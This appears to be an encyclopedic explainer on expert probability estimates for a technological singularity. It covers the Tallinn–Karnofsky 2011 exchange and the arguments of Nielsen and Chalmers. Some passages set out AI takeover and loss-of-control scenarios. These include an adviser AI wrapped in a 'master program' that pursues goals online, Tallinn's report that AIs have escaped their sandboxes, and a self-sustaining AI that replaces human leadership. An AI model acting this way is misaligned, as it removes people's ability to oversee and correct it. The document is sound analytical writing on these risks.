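# The probability of a technological singularity this century: expert estimates and the reasoning behind them

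## What a singularity is, and what it means to give it a probability

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines more capable than people make technological change far faster than ever before. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of something like it in the 1950s, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the term. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), economists and forecasters have since tried to say how likely it is. Some put the chance of it happening before 2100 at ten percent or more, others put it far lower, and some refuse to give a number. They disagree partly about the evidence, but they also use the word for different events, so estimates that seem to conflict may not be estimates of the same thing.

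### Three meanings of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature, some about AI and some about technology in general. Nearly all the estimates are based on three of them.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The term now refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next.

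Good's definition guarantees only the start of this process. A machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at machine design, but later improvements may not come as quickly as early ones. If each is harder to find than the last, the loop can continue but slow down. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) makes this point and also divides the loop according to what the AI improves. Better software can feed back within months, since training a leading model takes about three. Better chip designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build. An intelligence explosion might therefore be sudden or fairly drawn out, depending on which of these improvements it needs.

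Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's runaway process and emphasized what people can know about it. He described it as the moment when people have to throw out their existing models because "a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would outpace us in a similar way. Von Neumann, the earliest user of the word, seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and allowed that it might come from computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology as well as AI.

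In the remaining, mathematical sense, a quantity has a singularity if it grows without limit as a definite date approaches. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, because every doubling takes the same time. But if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Economists have fitted curves of this type to the long history of population and output.

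Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, each is shorter than the one before, but the total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects infinity in practice, and Sandberg found few, if any, defenders of the idea. People use singular curves because they fit well for a stretch of time, after which something the model leaves out must take over. The fact that nothing physical can become infinite is therefore a poor objection to a technological singularity.

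Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, Vinge's "event horizon", and Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that the three support one another in their modest forms. Their strong forms conflict, so evidence for one can be evidence against another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer hardware smoothly to 2099 assumes that prediction still works after superhuman AI, which contradicts the strong form of Vinge's thesis, and that the trend keeps its present pace, which contradicts the strong form of Good's.

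A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react to or correct. On the introductory site AISafety.info, the term covers any sudden transition to superintelligence, with or without self-improvement. Someone can also expect an intelligence explosion without a hard takeoff. According to the site, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

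### From a meaning to an event

Some prominent people think the singularity has already started. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund the same thing in October, in a speech he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). Clark meant that AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence was work that AI had done at the frontier of mathematics, biology and robotics, but he told his audience to expect the general acceleration of science in the coming years. His evidence therefore doesn't settle how likely that acceleration is or how large it would be.

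To give that question a probability, forecasters need an event that an observer could later judge to have happened or not. They commonly use four such events.

The simplest claim to state is that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual tasks a person can, will arrive by a given date. Good and Vinge would both have called this the threshold of a singularity. An estimate of when it arrives doesn't cover what happens afterward.

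Vinge's definition can't be tested directly, because no judge could certify that prediction has become impossible. Forecasters instead use superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and ask whether it will arrive within a stated number of years of human-level AI. The number matters a great deal, because a gap of two years would suggest a runaway process, while a gap of fifty would look like ordinary engineering. "Much better" is also somewhat vague. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and Vinge had doubted whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Judges might therefore disagree about whether a million fast copies of a competent engineer would qualify as superintelligence.

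For Good's loop, the event usually chosen is the full automation of AI research. Davidson and his co-authors take as their central case AI systems that do all the research and engineering at the leading AI companies. This is fairly easy to check, but it only marks the point at which the loop closes, and progress might jump once and then slow. A stricter test also requires a minimum speed of progress, though Davidson and his co-authors concede that any threshold is "fairly arbitrary". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used such a threshold in its survey. It presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. A respondent could answer "very likely" while believing that AI will never do nearly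 all research and development, and so that the explosion will never happen.

In economics, the mathematical meaning becomes explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times faster than it does today. The threshold is usually set at 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in a little over two and a half years. Of the four events, this would be the hardest to dispute afterwards, because statisticians already measure output. The threshold is also very high. In the most extreme of three economic scenarios Anthropic published in September 2026, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work and does nearly all of it on its own. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that this would probably require AI that improves itself. Yet growth in that scenario reaches 15 percent a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research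 maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). AI could therefore improve itself and do most knowledge work while the economy grew at only half the rate that counts as explosive.

### Credences, priors and conditions

The probability of a singularity is a credence, or a person's degree of belief, because there are no past singularities from which to calculate a frequency. A credence corresponds to the odds at which that person would bet, so someone with a credence of 10 percent should think it fair to stake one dollar to win nine. A single outcome cannot show such a number to be wrong, since things with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. But others can examine the reasoning behind it and whether it fits the person's other beliefs.

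A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering the specific evidence for or against it. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats learning as the revision of priors. James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, recounts that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind. No evidence can change a prior of zero. Bayesians revise a prior by multiplying its odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence is ten times more likely if a singularity is coming than if it is not. The one who began at 1 percent ends at about 9 percent, and the one who began at 20 percent ends at about 71, so the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to about 62 even though they agree on the strength of the evidence.

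A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Many published probabilities of superintelligence are conditional on human-level AI, so multiplying them by the probability of human-level AI gives a lower figure for both happening.

All this allows one person to hold very different numbers for the four events. Take an imaginary economist who expects AI to become extremely capable and expects the physical economy to respond slowly:

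| Event | Her credence | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated by 2100 | 90% | The work happens on computers, and results are quick to check |
| Human-level AI by 2100 | 85% | It requires every other intellectual task as well |
| Superintelligence within five years of human-level AI, if that arrives by 2100 | 40% | Ideas may get harder to find about as fast as machine researchers multiply |
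| World output growing 30% a year at some time before 2100 | 10% | Factories, power plants and permits take time, however clever the planner |

These estimates are consistent. Her 40 percent is conditional, so her credence that human-level AI arrives by 2100 and superintelligence follows within five years is 0.85 × 0.40, or 34 percent. Asked for "the chance of a singularity", she could honestly answer 90 percent or 10 percent, depending on which event she had in mind. She would contradict herself only if her estimates broke the rules that connect the events. For example, if she thought human-level AI always brings automated AI research, she could not give human-level AI 95 percent and automated research 90.

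### The chance of a singularity and the chance of disaster

The probability of a singularity is different from the probability that AI kills everyone, though people often quote them as one number. None of the definitions above includes an outcome for humanity. Good thought the survival of mankind depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added a proviso, which many quotations drop, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge was much gloomier, but even he listed human extinction as one possibility among several. The science-fiction writer David Brin distinguished between "positive" and "negative" singularities, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have since charted four paths for the American economy to 2050, two of which are an upside singularity and a downside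 one, according to Moneywise.

The chance that a singularity causes mass death is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance of mass death if it does. Someone who puts these at 30 percent and 10 percent gets the same 3 percent as someone who puts them at 5 percent and 60 percent, although the two disagree sixfold on each question. An estimate of AI catastrophe in general is an even weaker guide to the chance of a singularity, because AI could do terrible harm without one, for instance by helping a person design a pathogen. It can be higher or lower than the same person's estimate of a singularity.

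The two numbers are linked, though, by the speed of the change. Ord argues that self-improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Someone who expects a hard takeoff therefore has reason to assign a higher probability to disaster, given a singularity, than someone who expects the same change to take decades.

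## Jaan Tallinn's "double digits" and the argument behind them

In a phone call on 10 May 2011, Jaan Tallinn estimated the probabilities of a hard takeoff and of disaster. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found the internet-calling company Skype, was by then giving money to people who worried about advanced AI. He was speaking with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was doing useful work. Its researchers hoped to learn how to make a very powerful AI "friendly", meaning safe for people, before anyone built one.

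*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrase of the call and the emails the two men exchanged until 24 June. Both edited the paraphrase, so it shows what each was willing to endorse, which may differ from what he said on the phone. In Karnofsky's notes on hard takeoff, Tallinn had said it was very important to prevent a takeoff that gives humans no time to react. Tallinn changed this to say that all hard takeoffs are dangerous, because people can neither correct nor reverse them. When Karnofsky asked about the change, Tallinn offered to add "by definition we simply won't have time to react", but the published version doesn't include those words.

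### What the figures covered

Karnofsky had suggested that people working with computers might gain a super-powerful technology, or much better tools for understanding intelligence, before any computer took off on its own. Tallinn agreed that this could happen but said "we're still left with a probability in double digits this century". The figure is therefore his probability of a hard takeoff by 2100 after allowing for at least some of the ways one might not happen, and is not conditional on human-level AI arriving first.

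Earlier in the call he had also put "the probability of us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, without attaching a date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what other writers call human-level AI. He used the figure to explain his attitude, which he compared to that of someone with a terminal disease who is simply trying to stay alive.

"Double digits" covers everything from 10 to 99 percent, and Tallinn didn't narrow it down. His two statements therefore reveal little about how dangerous he thought a hard takeoff would be. For example, estimates of 50 percent for a hard takeoff and 10 percent for death from AI are both in double digits, and so are estimates of 15 and 12 percent. If an AI disaster could only come through a hard takeoff, the first pair would imply an 80 percent chance of surviving one, and the second a 20 percent chance. Karnofsky gave no number of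 his own for either event.

### Tallinn's reasons

Tallinn never wrote out how he reached his figure. He suggested that he and Karnofsky spend a day going over all the evidence to see whether their estimates came closer together. Instead, they exchanged emails for six weeks, and his reasons are scattered through them.

Tallinn called intelligence "highly explosive" and pointed to the disruption humans have caused over the last 100,000 years. People have wiped out many other species as a side effect of their activities. If machines became as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond insects, he found it hard to imagine the world not changing completely. This is a good reason to expect a large gap in intelligence to matter, but a much weaker reason to expect the gap to open this century, or to open too fast for people to respond.

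Karnofsky wasn't sure that a machine, however intelligent, could find a better way of turning data into predictions than the human one, which came out of millions of years of real-world trial and error that the machine would not have. Tallinn gave four reasons for thinking that human cognition is far from the best possible. It is recent in evolutionary terms, and so probably unrefined. It arose from unsuitable materials, in bodies with many other functions to perform. Natural selection favoured the survival of genes over clear thinking, which is why people have so many cognitive biases. Finally, a non-human mind, such as one able to follow extremely long chains of inference, would probably find easy improvements that people miss.

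Karnofsky accepted some of this, but he pictured programmers copying the human method into a computer in a pure form. Such a machine would be free of human biases and have its non-human abilities from the start, so those advantages weren't evidence that it would improve further. He gave some weight to the points that evolution had built the human method recently and awkwardly, but couldn't tell whether they outweighed all that trial and error. He concluded that there was a "substantial probability" that an AGI could improve its own method, and a substantial probability that it could not, at least not efficiently. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if "substantial" means at least 30 percent, Karnofsky's doubt divides Tallinn's figure by at most a little over three.

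A machine able to improve AI would also need developers to let it, and Tallinn thought they would be eager to. Software teams are always looking for programming talent, and an early AGI would have plenty. Machines are useful partners because they differ from people, and programmers already used compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, to compile the compilers' own code. The AGI could also write a successor instead of rewriting its own code. If several groups had AGIs, each would be under enormous pressure to make its own the most powerful.

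Karnofsky agreed that developers would use their tools to make better tools, but he couldn't see how a computer less intelligent than people could rewrite itself, alone, until it surpassed them. A chess program can learn by trial and error because programmers can simulate the game perfectly. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the whole world to learn general intelligence that way. Otherwise its developers would have to understand what intelligence consists of before they could tell it which changes were improvements, and by then they could build the AGI themselves.

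Developers have since built today's systems without that understanding. In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Tallinn said that companies grow current AI and then have to evaluate it to find out what it can do. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that people would work out the algorithm first. But Tallinn's examples of AI improving AI were coding agents that help build the infrastructure for training the next model, and software that helps design chips. In both, people and machines still work together, much as Karnofsky had expected.

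Tallinn and Karnofsky hardly disagreed on timing. In June 2011 Tallinn estimated a probability of "at least 10%" that AGI would be created within two decades, or by mid-2031. He offered no calculation and said he would update the estimate as knowledge about the brain and AI improved. In the same email he described AGI both as a machine at or above human level and as one that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task, so the estimate could be for human-level AI or for something closer to superintelligence. Karnofsky replied that it didn't sound unreasonable. He explained that by calling AGI very far off, he had meant that it was technologically distant and that many revolutionary but narrower AIs would come first, even if the whole process took only twenty years.

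### Software that advises but does not act

Karnofsky's most developed objection was that an AGI could recommend actions without taking them. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. His program would take a list of possible actions, predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, score the outcomes by what the user wanted, and report the best action. The user could examine the plan, add conditions and ask again. Only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of people and computers in 2011. He argued that nearly all software already worked in this general way, so those who expected AGI to be different should explain why.

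He pointed out that such a program could appear overnight without improving itself. Once programmers knew how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed people almost at once by running a known procedure faster. The same might happen with prediction. By the definition in his notes, this would still be a hard takeoff, even though no machine would be acting on its own. A double-digit chance of a hard takeoff would then include some cases very different from the one SIAI feared.

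Karnofsky thought a greedy owner could use the program to design superweapons and take control of the world. He thought research on friendly AI would do nothing to prevent this, because the danger comes from the owner.

Tallinn accepted that an adviser of this kind was possible but doubted that it would remain only an adviser. A short "master program" could repeatedly query it for the best next step toward some goal and carry out each step. In his example, the goal is to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere and the steps are packets of data to send over the internet. An owner could also ask the adviser how to improve its own code and then make the changes, which would start the loop of self-improvement after all. Tallinn also wasn't convinced that the prediction step was safe, because the program might take over more and more computing resources to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky replied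 that people predict the results of an action without performing it, and that he couldn't see where in a calculation the computer would start interfering with the world.

On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position in one sentence. He wrote that, leaving aside asteroids, wars and similar disruptions, Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would be an adviser AND that it would be free of side effects AND that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 percent based on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1 percent after considering other evidence.

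The heuristic comes from the rule for multiplying probabilities. Three conditions that are each 90 percent likely, given the ones before, are 73 percent likely together. For their joint probability to reach 99 percent, each would have to be about 99.7 percent likely, which is too much confidence to place in guesses about a machine that didn't exist. So the heuristic works well against the position Tallinn described, but it doesn't support his own figure. Three equally likely conditions have a joint probability below 10 percent only if each is less than about 46 percent likely. Counting the conditions can't show that, so he needed reasons to doubt each one.

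Karnofsky had not claimed 99 percent. He said the summary wasn't exactly his position, though it might be close enough for the time being. He also answered that "any prediction can be rephrased" to look like a product of indefinitely many conditions. He thought SIAI's case was the one that depended on a long chain of them. For its work to matter, there had to be a hard takeoff, it had to come from a program rewriting its own code, and it had to come before better tools made the work obsolete. A low probability for the safe adviser also doesn't imply a high probability for a hard takeoff. If Tallinn was right to give the adviser under 1 percent, the remaining probability would still include slow transitions, other kinds of AGI, and a century in which nobody builds one.

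### Narrow AI first, or the wrong framework

Karnofsky thought an AGI would most likely be an adviser, but he considered other outcomes more likely than any sudden AGI. He thought the most likely was that narrow AI, which is very good at some tasks and useless at others, would overtake SIAI's research. An AI that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level, might quickly reproduce everything SIAI had worked out and go much further. One that specialized in psychology and social science might show that a theory of friendliness would have practically no effect on what AGI developers did. Or a team with powerful narrow AI might gain control of the world's resources and stop everyone else's AI projects. He found it hard to imagine AGI arriving before anything like this had happened.

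Tallinn replied that one could not simply postulate such a team, any more than one could postulate an asteroid strike that afternoon. He saw a "nontrivial but significantly below 50% probability" that narrow AI would prevent AGI altogether. He also thought narrow AI would leave its owners vulnerable in areas where it was incompetent.

Most of these scenarios are much more relevant to whether SIAI's work was useful than to whether a singularity is coming. If a team used AI to invent superweapons and take over the world, the result would be very like a singularity, but with people still in charge. Narrow AI lowers the probability of a hard takeoff only if it delays or blocks more general AI, or gives people enough control to slow the transition.

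Amodei had a more basic objection. Tallinn had compared the situation to defusing a bomb, and Amodei doubted that anyone understood it well enough to make that comparison. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that the most likely possibility was that they "just won't apply at all" to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and trying to defuse it might set it off. He also thought that within a few years a company like Google or Facebook might come up with insights that changed how people thought about intelligent systems. Tallinn expected such insights to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, and possibly from Google.

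This objection is hard to include in an estimate because it has no rival scenario to weigh against a hard takeoff. It assigns a large share of the probability to outcomes nobody in the conversation had described. If that is right, Tallinn should have been less confident in SIAI's picture of a self-rewriting program. But it doesn't support putting the chance of a singularity near zero, since the outcomes nobody described could include other kinds of singularity. Karnofsky came to a similar view by the end. He thought there was a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that their conversations would "seem silly in 50 years".

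When Tallinn asked him to talk about probabilities rather than guarantees, Karnofsky said that putting a number on something he had very little sense of could make his message less clear. By "almost guaranteeing" he had meant a probability about as high as he would give on any question of this kind, and he wasn't sure how high that was. Tallinn replied that there is only one mathematically correct way to handle uncertainty and conjunctions. Karnofsky didn't dispute the mathematics, but he didn't think they had well-defined probabilities to put into it.

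### Where the two sides ended

The emails ended on 24 June, when the two men agreed to publish them. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered an adviser that appears overnight, and Karnofsky conceded that an AGI might be able to improve itself. But they still disagreed about the value of SIAI's work, and about why they disagreed. Tallinn thought the probability of the adviser scenario explained the whole disagreement. Karnofsky attributed it to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI.

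Several of their disagreements were about factual questions that events could settle: whether a machine can improve on human methods of prediction without long experiments in the real world, whether the first AGI will be an adviser, and whether people will connect a powerful adviser to something that acts. Karnofsky expected people to do this only once they were very confident that it was safe. Developers have since built agents that act as well as advise, and Tallinn told Manifold that existing AIs had already escaped several times from the restricted environments built to contain them.

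Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof, which no such event could settle. Tallinn argued that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so anyone who thought SIAI's work could not be useful had to prove it. Karnofsky argued that software had always behaved like a tool, so anyone who expected AGI to behave differently had to explain why. Whoever wins that argument can count every open question in their favour. This may be a sensible way to decide whether to fund research into a danger, where a small chance can be enough, but it doesn't produce a probability. A hard takeoff that nobody can rule out might still have only a 2 percent chance, and the exchange contains no calculation that would raise it to 10.

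### What Tallinn has said since

Tallinn doesn't appear to have replaced "double digits" with a single figure for a hard takeoff. His later numbers are for other events, and the danger he describes has also changed.

In *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, a talk at the University of British Columbia, Tallinn (2012) placed the argument in a longer history that he called the "intelligence stairway". He said evolution had been optimizing living things for some 4 billion years when humans appeared and, through technology, became more powerful optimizers than evolution. Computers smarter than their creators might be the next step. He thought catastrophe could be avoided either by building AI that collaborates with people or by confining AIs to narrow domains. He considered confinement more pragmatic, a position fairly close to Karnofsky's.

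He presented the stairway again in Sydney, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that he co-founded. There he explained why the next step might be quick. Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines* reports his argument that software already drove most technological progress, so computers that could program would "basically take over" that progress. He thought they could learn to program better than people because they already dominated us at chess, and because brains are made of atoms that obey simple laws. This argues that such machines are possible, but doesn't give a probability or a date. In the same year he worried that living just before a singularity was suspiciously improbable.

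In 2015, Tallinn told Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, that he hoped for more reports like the one Manhattan Project scientists produced before the first nuclear test, which analysed the chance that the explosion would burn up the atmosphere. Those scientists could calculate from known physics, but nobody has equations of that quality for a hard takeoff. He also said that philosophy now had to produce answers "in a decade or two", in the form of computer code, though this was a deadline for research and only indirectly a forecast.

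By 2018 he was less certain how things would go wrong. He still took Good's feedback loop seriously, but he had heard other plausible arguments and gave some probability to any in which he could find no flaw. In one of them, deep learning produces systems at or above human level that remain opaque even to themselves. There would be no sudden takeoff in a laboratory, but people would no longer be the best planners on Earth. Spreading his credence across more scenarios should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff unless his overall worry rose, but he gave no new figure. He said, half-jokingly, that he put a very significant probability on the human economy not surviving the introduction of human-level AI.

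Tallinn gave his clearest number in July 2019, in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. He put his median date for AGI in the 2040s, assuming no other catastrophe came first, and gave it a more than 1 percent chance of arriving within ten years. That median means he thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2050, and presumably a better one by 2100. He didn't say how likely AGI was to lead to a hard takeoff. If he thought the chance was one in five, his probability for both would still be in double digits, at 10 percent or more.

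In the same interview he moved away from the view he had defended in 2011. He now thought it might be a mistake to separate people developing AI from AI developing itself, an idea he took from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. The two could form a single system, each contributing some of the improvement. In response to Karnofsky's point about understanding intelligence first, he said that evolution had produced human minds by applying a huge amount of computation to a very simple process, and that developers might do the same without ever understanding the result.

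If so, the amount of computing power matters more than the number of years that pass. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said that people who trained these systems had not yet seen diminishing returns to computing power. Diminishing returns would have reassured him, because they would have suggested that something fundamental was still missing. He saw no such sign, so he preferred to measure the time humanity had left in computer clock cycles.

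By April 2026, Tallinn's timeline had shortened to "years, not decades". He called this estimate highly uncertain and told Manifold that he mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast he had supported, and to others who had thought about timelines. Counting his estimate alongside theirs therefore counts some of the same reasoning twice.

The interviewer also asked Tallinn for his "P(doom)", a popular term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Tallinn said he tried not to be explicit about it because he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if he stopped working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, he said, we would be "80% doomed or something". This is closer to a single number than anything he said in 2011, but it assumes he stops his work, which he had no intention of doing. If he believes his work reduces the risk at all, his actual figure is below 80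 percent, and he didn't say how far below. The figure also covers catastrophe with or without a hard takeoff.

He now most fears what he calls self-sustaining AI, which could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, finally replaces its chief executive, and carries on developing AI. That might take years and happen in full view. He also described an economy that gradually turns from serving people to serving AIs, but called this scenario probably not very likely because it has too many steps. He was applying his old objection about ANDs to his own story. He can still be very worried, because people are more likely to lose control in some way than in any one way he can describe.

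In December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years unless governments act, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). He called for a temporary halt to training new models, while existing ones stayed in use. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* that Tallinn "expects" extinction, but only if AI escapes human control. It is unclear how likely he thinks that is.

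Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) notes that some critics regard dire predictions by AI executives as a way to draw attention to their products. Tallinn isn't an executive, but he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so he has a financial stake in whether people believe AI is powerful. He gave his original estimate ten years before that investment, so the investment can't explain it.

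## Reasoning from separate steps and from priors

Four months before Tallinn gave Karnofsky his "double digits", the physicist Michael Nielsen published a calculation that reaches similar numbers. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's scenario into three events. Computers reach at least human intelligence within a hundred years (A). They then raise their own intelligence rapidly and repeatedly, until they far surpass people (B). This transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Nielsen assumed that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so the probability of a singularity is a product:

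P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

He asked which values a reasonable person could hold, given how little anyone understood about brains or AI, rather than arguing for particular ones. Someone who put A at 1 percent would be claiming a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and he didn't believe anyone had one. He found 99 percent just as hard to take seriously, because AI might depend on some unknown physical effect, or civilization might suffer a major collapse first. People also tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment he cited, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time.

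| Event | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Transformed world, given self-improvement | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2% to just over 70% | roughly 1% to 50% |

Someone who gives each step even odds gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. To get down to 0.2 percent, a person must be as sceptical as Nielsen allows at every step. He considered this an extreme position that would take considerable effort to defend, and pointed out that even one chance in 500 is close to a serious possibility.

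### Too many steps, or too few routes

The 12.5 percent depends on dividing the argument into three steps, and Nielsen could have chosen a different number of steps. Using more steps at even odds lowers the estimate without any new evidence about AI. Human-level AI needs enough computing power, the right algorithms and somebody to pay for it. Rapid self-improvement needs an AI that can do AI research, developers who let it do so, and improvements that don't become too hard to find. Counting each of these requirements as a step, along with the transformation of the world, makes seven. At even odds for each, the probability of all seven is 0.8 percent, a sixteenth of the earlier figure.

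Treating even odds as a neutral answer at every step is a mistake. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and if they have, the next one is often quite likely. For example, if developers have the computing power and the algorithms, somebody will probably pay. Seven steps at 90 percent each give an overall probability of 48 percent.

Nielsen's limits have the same weakness, because they depend on how many steps the question is split into. If no reasonable person can go below 10 percent on a poorly understood question, and the singularity is treated as one such question, the lowest reasonable estimate is 10 percent. Splitting it into his three steps, with his minimum for each, lowers that to 0.2 percent. Splitting it into seven steps with a minimum of 10 percent each lowers it to one in ten million.

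A chain of steps can also make an event look too unlikely by leaving out other ways for it to happen. Nielsen's formula gives no probability to a singularity that begins before AI reaches human level, or to one that begins with improved human brains. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But real routes are rarely independent. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as intelligence being much harder to engineer than people think, the total could be as low as 10 percent.

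Tallinn's objection to "too many ANDs" is therefore sound against a detailed story, but anyone who applies it also has to look for missing ORs, which are other ways the same event could happen. Dividing the event up differently and estimating its probability again can catch both errors. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong.

### Chalmers and the places where the argument could fail

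The philosopher David Chalmers used separate steps for another purpose, which was to make sceptics say exactly where they disagreed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades.
3. If so, superintelligence will follow within decades of that. He suggested that it should exceed the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

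Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the research. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition this narrow, because if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument's conclusion would be true by definition.

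Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two researchers on the future of AI, found a problem with this second argument. Even if intelligence evolves only through extraordinary luck, anyone who wonders about the question must live on a planet that had that luck, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that such worries made the evolutionary argument secondary.

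For the second premise, Chalmers needed AI to be made by a method that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably does qualify, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation is central to his case for human-level AI, but it doesn't clearly qualify, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers answered that emulated brains, run on fast computers or in large groups, would help people find a method that could be improved.

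The third premise is Good's feedback loop, which requires that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionally more intelligent machine. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself. He found it plausible that the gains would hold up, but he had no measurements to show it.

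An explosion in one machine ability, such as programming, might also bring little improvement in others, such as science or dealing with people. Chalmers expected enough abilities to improve together for the result to matter. He thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was motivation, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to continue.

He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040. He gave no probability for his other premises or for the absence of defeaters. His time limits are also loose enough that his argument could be right without a singularity this century, for example if human-level AI arrived in 2090 and superintelligence in 2130.

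The article drew 26 replies. By Chalmers's count, about four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea. The replies came from contributors to a journal symposium, so the count is not a survey of experts. His plan only partly worked, since only three of the seven who rejected the conclusion discussed his premises in detail.

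### Estimating from years without success

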